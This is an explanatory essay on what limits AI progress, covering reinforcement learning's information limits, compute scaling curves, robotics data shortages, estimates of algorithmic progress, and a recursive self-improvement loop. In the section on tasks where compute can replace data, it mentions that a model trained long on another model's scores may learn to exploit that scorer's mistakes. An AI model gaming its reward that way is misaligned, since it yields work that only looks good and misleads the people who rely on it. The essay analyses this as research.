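The improvement from 76 to 91 per cent fitted into 208 bits, far less than one page of text. So Ord's ratio of a million to one greatly understates what reinforcement learning can do for a given skill. But 208 bits is too little to teach a model much mathematics, so the model must already have known nearly everything it needed, and training got it to use that knowledge more reliably. Morris and colleagues mention that this family of models may have seen similar problems in its earlier training.

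The limits are clearest with isolated facts. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, hid secret numbers in some of the training examples and trained the same small set of added parameters with ordinary training and with reinforcement learning. Ordinary training stored 92 per cent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 per cent in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning stored none, because a model has to guess a secret before it can get a reward for it. A blind guess at an eight-digit number has a one in 100 million chance of being right, whereas ordinary training gives the model the number every time the example comes up.

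New ways of solving a problem lie somewhere between facts and existing skills. Shen and colleagues trained small models on human chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made correct moves that the model already preferred more likely. On hard ones, it sometimes brought a correct move with an initial probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also made many wrong moves more likely.

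Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found a similar mixture in language models. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, one model's success rate on a planning task called BoxNet rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34 to 51 per cent, so the training had made some very rare successes more common. In mathematics, by contrast, the trained model usually did better on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the original when both had 1,024 attempts.

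The same study gives some support to Ord's worry about breadth. When two models were trained on the same mathematics problems, often one improved on tests of other subjects while the other got worse. Success in mathematics was therefore a poor guide to how a model's scores in other subjects would change.

### How performance grows with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time (the running time of single AI chips) measuring how performance grows with the compute used for reinforcement learning. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

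R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of new problems that the model solves after training with compute C, and R0 is its share at the start. A is the ceiling that this share approaches as compute increases. Cmid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 2 for the paper's best method, so the model gets about 90 per cent of the total gain with three times Cmid and about 99 per cent with ten times Cmid.

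In the largest experiment, the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The fitted ceiling for their best method was 61 per cent, so if the curve is right, getting this model much higher would require changing something other than the amount of compute.

| Change | Effect on the fitted curve |
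|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer | Raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A newer formula for adjusting the probabilities | Raised the ceiling by a large margin |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| Larger batches of problems | Slower start, higher ceiling |
| A much larger model | Much higher ceiling; it passed the small model's results with a sixth of the compute |
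| Less idle time between writing attempts and training | Much faster, nearly the same ceiling |
| Different ways of scaling the marks | Little effect on the ceiling |

The arithmetic helped because the developers used one program to write the attempts and another to train on them. Small rounding differences gave the same token different probabilities in the two programs, which disrupted training. This limit came from a detail of the software, and more hardware would not have removed it. These effects don't simply add up, though. When the researchers combined the best choices and reversed them one at a time, most reversals slowed training but barely changed the ceiling.

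*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) counts the data and the quality of the checker among the things that can change the limit on a model's performance. This makes sense, because a checker that accepts wrong answers trains the model to produce them.

The ceiling is hard to predict from the early part of a run. Cheng and colleagues fitted the S-shaped curve and a formula with no ceiling, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Both fitted almost perfectly. When they nearly doubled the compute, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but often failed for coding and planning.

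The best way to allocate compute changes as the amount available grows. *IsoCompute Playbook* found that the ideal number of attempts per problem rises with compute and then stops rising.

According to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), extra attempts help by reducing interference between problems, which occurs when learning to solve one problem makes the model worse at another.

Shen and colleagues asked how to divide a budget between training on human games and reinforcement learning. For their smallest model in this test, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the budget grew. But models with a lower loss on human games ended up solving more puzzles, and those trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Reinforcement learning therefore works better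 when combined with more human data, and a developer who runs short of text will probably gain less from it.

In a simulated world, experience has no such limit. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs to play two simulated games, Starpilot and Craftax. Their fitted laws imply that ten times the compute is best spent on a model about 2.7 times as large, trained on about 3.7 times as much experience. This is close to Chinchilla's rule, except that the computer generates the extra data. The laws predicted results well for runs with up to 100 times more compute, but only when the researchers rated programs by how often they outscored one another. In Craftax, the best model size sometimes shrank as compute grew, and the researchers doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

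### Whether the gains can continue

Developers began with little reinforcement learning, so they could add much more. Khatri and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75 per cent as much compute as its training on text. A 27-fold increase would make the two equal. After that, each tenfold increase would multiply the project's total compute several times.

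In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to get the same gain as from 100 times more computation when the model answers. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he estimates that an improvement as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, compared with about a hundredfold increase in training on text.

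Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The shortage of bits also doesn't explain Ord's estimate by itself. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times more compute to teach the same thing, ability would start improving later but would still improve as much with each tenfold increase in compute. Progress would slow only if the inefficiency grew during training, as it may when developers move to longer tasks. The millionfold figure is best read as a rough warning about costs.

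### Robots

A robot that learns by acting has to wait for each physical action to finish. If one attempt at picking up a cup takes a minute, 44 million attempts would take one robot 84 years. Someone also has to put the cup back each time and decide whether the attempt succeeded.

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. A robot needs video matched with the exact movements of its motors, and the largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data. People had gathered it in under a year by steering robots through tasks by remote control. At that rate, he calculates, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up with language models.

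This shows the size of the gap, but it isn't a forecast. If the amount collected each year doubled annually, the total would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years, and 100,000 robots working day and night could collect that much in one year. Robots also may not need as much experience as language models do. A child learns to handle cups and towels in a few years with one body, so a better learning method might need far less data.

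Goldberg considers three other sources of data:

- Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, and even for backflips. It is unreliable for handling objects, because friction and small changes in shape are hard to measure and model. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it.
- Internet video is plentiful. YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of it, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry. But a flat picture doesn't record the exact movements of fingers and objects in three dimensions, and Goldberg does not expect researchers to solve this problem soon.
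- Working robots collect data as they earn money. In four years, package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 robot-years of data while sorting over 100 million packages. Waymo's driverless taxis also collect data as they work.

Ambi's real data is already many times larger than the one-year collection, but it covers a narrow range of movements. A general-purpose robot needs experience of many tasks and places, and no such robots exist yet to collect it. Goldberg therefore advises companies to program much of a robot's behaviour with established engineering methods, put it to work on one job, and use the data it collects to teach it related jobs. He agrees that learning from data will eventually be the better approach, and disagrees mainly about how soon.

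Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA are more optimistic. According to The Robot Report, they expect humanoid robots to perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*, Goldberg and Euchner (2026) return to the shortage of real-world data, which they describe as most serious for skills that need dexterity.

### Where compute can replace data

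Compute can replace data when a computer can run the attempts, score them reliably and succeed often enough to have something to learn from.

| Task | What an attempt takes | What decides the score | Can compute replace data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | Seconds on one chip | The rules | Almost entirely |
| Mathematics with known answers, code with tests | Thousands of tokens or more | A checking program | Largely, once a model trained on text succeeds sometimes |
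| Walking and flying robots | Time in a simulator | The simulator | Largely |
| Handling objects | Real time on a real robot | Sensors or a person | Only in part, until simulators improve |
| Isolated facts | A guess | Someone who knows the fact | No |
| Long professional projects | Weeks of work, often with other people | Clients, colleagues or later events | Only for the parts that a program can check |

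Tasks can move up this table. An accurate simulator of friction and soft materials would let developers train robot hands with compute instead of years of practice, but they would first have to measure how real objects behave. Developers can also use a second model to score written work. Those scores will include some mistakes, and a model trained on the scores for long enough may learn to exploit the mistakes instead of doing better work.

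Learning from long projects is the hardest to speed up with more computing hardware. A law firm may not find out for years whether it drafted a contract well, if a dispute ever tests it. A model could write a million versions overnight, but the firm would still have to wait for a dispute to test the one it used.

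## How much learning algorithms contribute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, as training methods improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 survey of chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem, which found that the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. These figures are probably too high for computing in general, because researchers tend to measure the fields that are improving fastest.

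### Compute saved at equal loss

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain. This is the compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs. Chinchilla's way of dividing compute between parameters and tokens gives a simple example:

1. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that took 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP.
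2. With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla law puts Gopher's loss at 2.00.
3. At 20 tokens per parameter, the law gives the same loss for a model with 46 billion parameters trained on 910 billion tokens. That takes 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP.
4. The gain is 5.0 divided by 2.5, or 2.

The better split between model size and training data had the same effect as doubling the hardware. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, it would be equivalent to about 3.4 times the hardware, so the size of the gain is uncertain even in this simple case.

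If learning algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 FLOP in five years.

### How fast methods improve

Researchers mostly estimate how fast learning algorithms improve each year by comparing the training compute, test scores and release dates of companies' models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, reviews these estimates, including two by Ho and his colleagues, one by Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and one by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

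| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 16 times | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 |
| Ho's own best guess, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are wide partly because companies rarely publish their training compute. The methods are also fragile. Scher picks a level of performance, finds the models that reached it, and measures how quickly their training compute fell. Few models reach the same level, so a single pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If compute kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

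The alternative is to fit one formula to all the models. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024, but they assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that, without this assumption, the growth rate could be up to nine times lower.

The studies also measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only training on text. It leaves out reasoning training, which, according to Epoch AI's list, brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Scher's method measures how little compute later developers need to match a level somebody has already reached, which they can do partly by distillation from a larger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. But the 3 per cent doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model, and a company trying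 to reach a new level has no such model to copy. Its methods may therefore be improving by much less than a factor of 16 a year.

One long-running example gives a lower rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Ho's best guess is that algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, but he finds this rate hard to explain. At that rate, methods should have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, yet the two networks have fairly similar designs. He thinks larger training runs and better data account for much of the difference in efficiency.

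### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They started from the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. Then they ran ablations on a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, removing or replacing one part at a time and measuring how much compute it needed to reach the same loss.

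Most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for untested inventions included, the total saving for small models stayed below a factor of 100.

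They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to bring the loss within 3.4 of its estimated floor, and 29 times as much to bring it within 2.5. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run.

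A new method's advantage over an old one grows if it improves faster as compute increases. Suppose the old method needs 100 times more compute to halve the gap between its loss and the lowest achievable loss, and the new one needs only 50 times more. Each halving then doubles the new method's compute advantage, without any further invention. Most later changes to the Transformer did not have this effect. A version with several parts returned to their 2017 form needed more compute than the modern one, but the ratio was about the same at every size.

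Extending these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, gave this breakdown:

| Change | Gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla's split of parameters and tokens | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both matter more in larger runs. The total is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold estimate, and equals an average improvement of 2.1-fold a year over 11 years. For a developer using only 10^16 FLOP, methods improved perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies for a decade.

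The measured rate of improvement also depends on which method is used as the baseline. If developers had invented nothing after the modern Transformer and simply trained larger ones, their methods would still seem to improve by 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. A high rate measured against an old method therefore doesn't show that developers are still finding better ones.

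These figures are extrapolated far beyond the scale of the experiments. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning Transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The small experiments are good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but the factor of 352 could be far from the true value.

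Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why so many gains depend on scale. Developers expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that would work best without it. If so, a developer whose compute stopped growing might find other kinds of improvement. We can't tell how many there are from a period when compute was growing rapidly.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

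Better text also lets a model reach the same score with less compute, and most estimates count this as algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published method of building and training a model and one public text collection. They trained models on combinations of method and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions.

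By 2025, better text had produced a 12.0-fold saving and better training recipes a 3.7-fold saving. The combined saving was only about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two would give. So the gains from data and recipes seem to overlap too.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models matters little, because much of that work lets developers use more compute. In a large run, the adjustments to the parameters can grow out of control or shrink to nothing, or the machine can run out of memory, and small experiments don't measure the benefit of preventing these failures. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. The result therefore applies best to small models and multiple-choice tests.

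Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies AI safety, comes to a similar view in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). His example is nanochat, a small training program that matches GPT-2 on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests for about $73, compared with about $43,000 for OpenAI's original run. He roughly divides the 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from running the same calculations more efficiently, and 8-fold from better data. These are guesses that he chose to fit the total, but they illustrate how little of a large saving may come from the learning algorithm. He estimates that core learning methods have improved less than tenfold since the Transformer arrived, or about 30 per cent a year.

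Byrnes draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge saw signs of a shift by 2025: laboratories were adopting larger changes to their networks, and reinforcement learning had started to work well. But he counted reinforcement learning as partly a success of data, because it has to start from a model trained on text.

The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross had made a broader case for data about a decade earlier. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he looked at six famous advances and asked how old their main algorithm and their main dataset were at the time:

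| Advance | Age of the algorithm, years | Age of the dataset, years |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet recognises objects, 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games, 2015 | 23 | 2 |
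| Average | 18 | under 3 |

If an advance comes soon after the dataset it uses but long after the algorithm, the lack of that dataset probably delayed it. Wissner-Gross offered this as a hypothesis and suggested that concentrating on datasets might speed up breakthroughs tenfold.

His choice of cases and dates weakens the comparison. All six cases are successes, so the list leaves out large datasets that led nowhere and new algorithms that worked at once. He dated each algorithm from an early ancestor, although most of the programs used a later variant, and the changes may be why it worked. GoogLeNet's network design, for example, was new in 2014. He dated each dataset from when it was assembled, even when the material was much older. Researchers also tend to build a dataset when they think their methods are ready for it. He also left out computing power, which grew enormously between each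 algorithm's invention and its eventual success. Deep Blue depended on special chips that searched about 200 million chess positions a second, and AlphaZero later played better without any human games. The comparison shows that old ideas can become useful many years later, but it doesn't show that a lack of data caused the delay.

### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that computing power decides which ideas succeed. He saw the same pattern across seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computing, above all search and learning, then overtook those programs. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

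Gundlach's results fit this pattern, because the most valuable change benefited more from each increase in compute. The main objection is that somebody still has to invent such a method. The LSTM was also a general learning method that improved with more compute, but by Gundlach's extrapolation, a developer who had kept using it would have needed about 350 times as much compute in 2023. That is roughly four years of growth at the usual rate of about four times a year.

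So the lesson is good advice about which algorithms to look for. It doesn't support the direct hardware claim, since more computing power would not have turned an LSTM into a Transformer. It gives more support to the indirect claim, because researchers could see how much better the Transformer was only after training large ones.

### A brain-like algorithm on a gaming PC

Byrnes thinks that a much better algorithm would make today's huge computers unnecessary. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he imagines that someone already knows how to build a system as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann and has spent a few years making it efficient. He gave a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to consumers, could run it at human speed. His argument goes like this:

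1. The brain shows that some algorithm can do the job, so the brain's own computation is an upper bound on what is needed.
2. Signals cross the brain's synapses about 10^13 to 10^14 times a second. Each takes about one FLOP to represent, so 10^14 FLOP/s should be more than enough. This is near the low end of Carlsmith's range.
3. A program that uses the brain's methods directly needs far less computation than one that simulates neurons, perhaps a hundredth as much.
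4. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but has learned at most about 10^11 bits of information, which fits in 12.5 gigabytes.
5. The innate design of the learning algorithm is simple enough for a small team of programmers to work out.

For the third step, he compares two ways of multiplying numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them, which takes vastly more work for the same answer. A real example is the Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, computers running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play the games, but a perfect imitation needed about 3,000 megahertz.

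The fourth step may be the most important, because storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100,000 gigabytes, far more than a gaming PC can hold. Byrnes's limit is a hundred times Landauer's estimate of what people remember, so it isn't obviously too low. But Landauer left out skills, and nobody knows how much of the synapses' detail the brain needs for thinking.

Other people dispute the first and last steps. A chip may be badly suited to the brain's algorithm, in which case it could need more operations than the brain does. Byrnes acknowledges that one kind of hardware may suit the algorithm far better than another. Evolution may also have built more into the brain than a small team could easily reproduce. When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for running human-level AI, at least 3,000 times his figure. Few of them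 explained their reasons, and the question set a lower standard than matching von Neumann, so the forecast shows disagreement with Byrnes more than it refutes him.

Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence could probably run human-level intelligence on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. Byrnes doubts this because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which seems too little to hold what a person knows about the world.

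If Byrnes is right, hardware stopped being the limit before 2023, and what's missing is knowledge of the right algorithm. But his 75 per cent estimate applies only once someone has found that algorithm, so it doesn't indicate how long the search will take. He also expects the algorithm to need little compute to train, which would let a small group test many versions quickly. Thousands of researchers have had machines of that size for years without finding it, but this is only weak evidence against his view, because most of them weren't looking for a brain-like method.

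### Whether research needs more computing

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models. Most of the rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Companies evidently believe that experiments are worth a great deal of computing.

A laboratory with little compute may miss good ideas or keep bad ones, because small experiments can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an invention that helps at large scale may seem unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small test. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described ideas that work in small tests but fail in large ones.

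More researchers might make up for this by choosing their experiments better. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that keeps its costs down will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort F with this standard formula:

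F = (g × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − g) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute used for research, L is the number of researchers, g sets the importance of compute, and σ measures how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other. Suppose g is one half and a laboratory starts with one unit of each input, then increases its researchers 100-fold. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even an unlimited number of researchers could only double it. Whenever σ is below 1, the amount of compute limits how far adding researchers can raise research effort.

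Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff, wages and computing of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two versions of the model gave opposite answers:

| What compute buys | Estimated σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Any experiments, measured in FLOP | 2.58 | Researchers can easily replace compute |
| Experiments close in size to the largest models | −0.10 | Researchers can hardly replace compute at all |

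The model doesn't allow values below zero, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimates differ because the price of a FLOP fell relative to wages, while the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages. In both cases, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. That growing share means they were substituting compute for labor if compute was getting cheaper relative to wages, but that they couldn't easily do without compute if it was getting more expensive.

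The data can't settle which version is right, because it consists of 27 yearly observations and the staff figures include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on one news report about OpenAI, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same year that suggests a much higher proportion. An error in this proportion would matter little if the true proportion stayed constant, but a change over time could badly distort the second result. An experiment that randomly assigned research teams different amounts of compute would be much more informative, though expensive.

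### AI systems that improve AI

The question matters more if AI systems can do the research themselves. Better algorithms would then produce more capable AI, which would find still better algorithms, a loop called recursive self-improvement. According to Whitfill and Wu, this loop could speed up without new hardware if σ is above 1, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, each discovery would have to make the next one easier, which they consider fairly implausible.

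Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating σ. They work out the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both roughly triple each year, which makes the return 1.
2. The help that AI gives is the rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI.
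3. The response of capability is the number of points gained when algorithms improve by a factor of e, about 2.7. Past models suggest 6.5 points.

The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1, so each point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To estimate the actual rise, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with AI. Models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is roughly 4. They consider the survey figure too high and conclude that the loop can't yet sustain itself but is getting stronger.

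This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows the same calculation with other rates from this section and everything else unchanged.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Rise in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues, 2025) | 1.6 | 9% |
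| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

At ten times a year, the estimated 9 per cent would be enough for a runaway loop. But the higher rates probably include gains from larger training runs or from copying stronger models, which extra research alone would not have produced. Ho considers both effects and thinks a runaway loop is less likely than he used to, mainly because he expects compute to be a serious bottleneck. The judgement that the loop is still too weak seems reasonable, but the margin is much less certain than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests.

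AI seems to be becoming more useful in research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. When Anthropic compared research decisions made by AI models and people, its Mythos Preview model did better than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025.

The loop of AI improving AI could still stall if AI improves only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI research cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. The whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. Reliance on human work can slow the loop in the same way. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), more capable AI reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do, while more efficient AI does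 more of the tasks it can already do. But the model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether hardware would stop the loop.

A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the objection that AI would need millions of records of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage would slow the loop but probably not stop it from accelerating.

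Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. A computer can quickly check whether a new algorithm reduces a model's loss, so AI may become very good at finding such algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow ability from the broader ones that most jobs require. AI could find better training methods at an accelerating rate and still improve only slowly at work that a computer can't check.

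## What the record of large models shows about each constraint

If throughput alone limited models, their ability would track their training compute. If a shortage of data limited them, each tenfold increase in training on text would improve ability less than the one before. If algorithms limited them, better methods would raise ability without more compute. Companies have released enough models to check these predictions, although they seldom change one input at a time and publish less about each new generation.

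### Compute and ability since 2023

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The 90 per cent ranges are 6 to 11 and 13 to 18, so the speed-up is probably real. If ability simply followed compute, the best score should have risen at a steady rate.

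The most capable models also used less compute than the fivefold trend suggests. That trend would have multiplied compute by 56 in the two and a half years after GPT-4, but most of the best models from that period used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The largest training runs kept growing, but they often produced models no better than competing models.

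The table compares pairs of models, using ECI scores from Epoch AI.

| From | To | Change in training compute | Rise in ECI, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 65 billion | 13 times | 18 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 50 times | 12 |
| Gopher | Chinchilla | About the same | 7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | o3, a reasoning model (2025) | Less than 3 times | 21 |
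| o3 | Grok 4 | At least 8 times | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Probably less | 13 |

The two Llama rows come closest to a controlled test, because Meta trained the models in each family with much the same methods and text. More compute raised scores by roughly 15 points per tenfold increase in the first family and 7 in the second. A year's fivefold increase is 0.7 of a tenfold one on a logarithmic scale, so compute alone would add 5 to 11 points a year. That is enough to explain the progress before April 2024 but not the 15 points a year since. This is only a rough check, because the scores of older and smaller models are uncertain by ten points or more.

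The other rows are hard to reconcile with the idea that throughput alone matters. OpenAI's o3 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4 with less than three times the compute, while xAI used at least eight times o3's compute and only matched its score.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the cause of the faster progress by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each predicted the scores of later models. On three measures, including ECI, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The jump to reasoning models also explains why the speed-up seems to begin in April 2024, five months before the first of them came out. The earlier analysis forced its two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would have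 pulled the bend to an earlier date.

The fourth measure, an index of programming tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not concentrated on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress therefore sped up most where reinforcement learning can produce its own data, and may not have sped up much elsewhere.

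The apparent size of the acceleration also depends on the scale. The forum post *General capability* compares ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The pairs in the table depend less on the scale, because a model that scored higher with less compute would still score higher on a stretched scale.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 13 points higher.

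OpenAI has not published either figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, about 40 per cent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be 1.2 to 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6 to 29 times as much as GPT-4 used. No single cluster was big enough. In an interview quoted in *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the company had to train the model across several.

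The model was poorly received, and headlines said that scaling was dead. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic.

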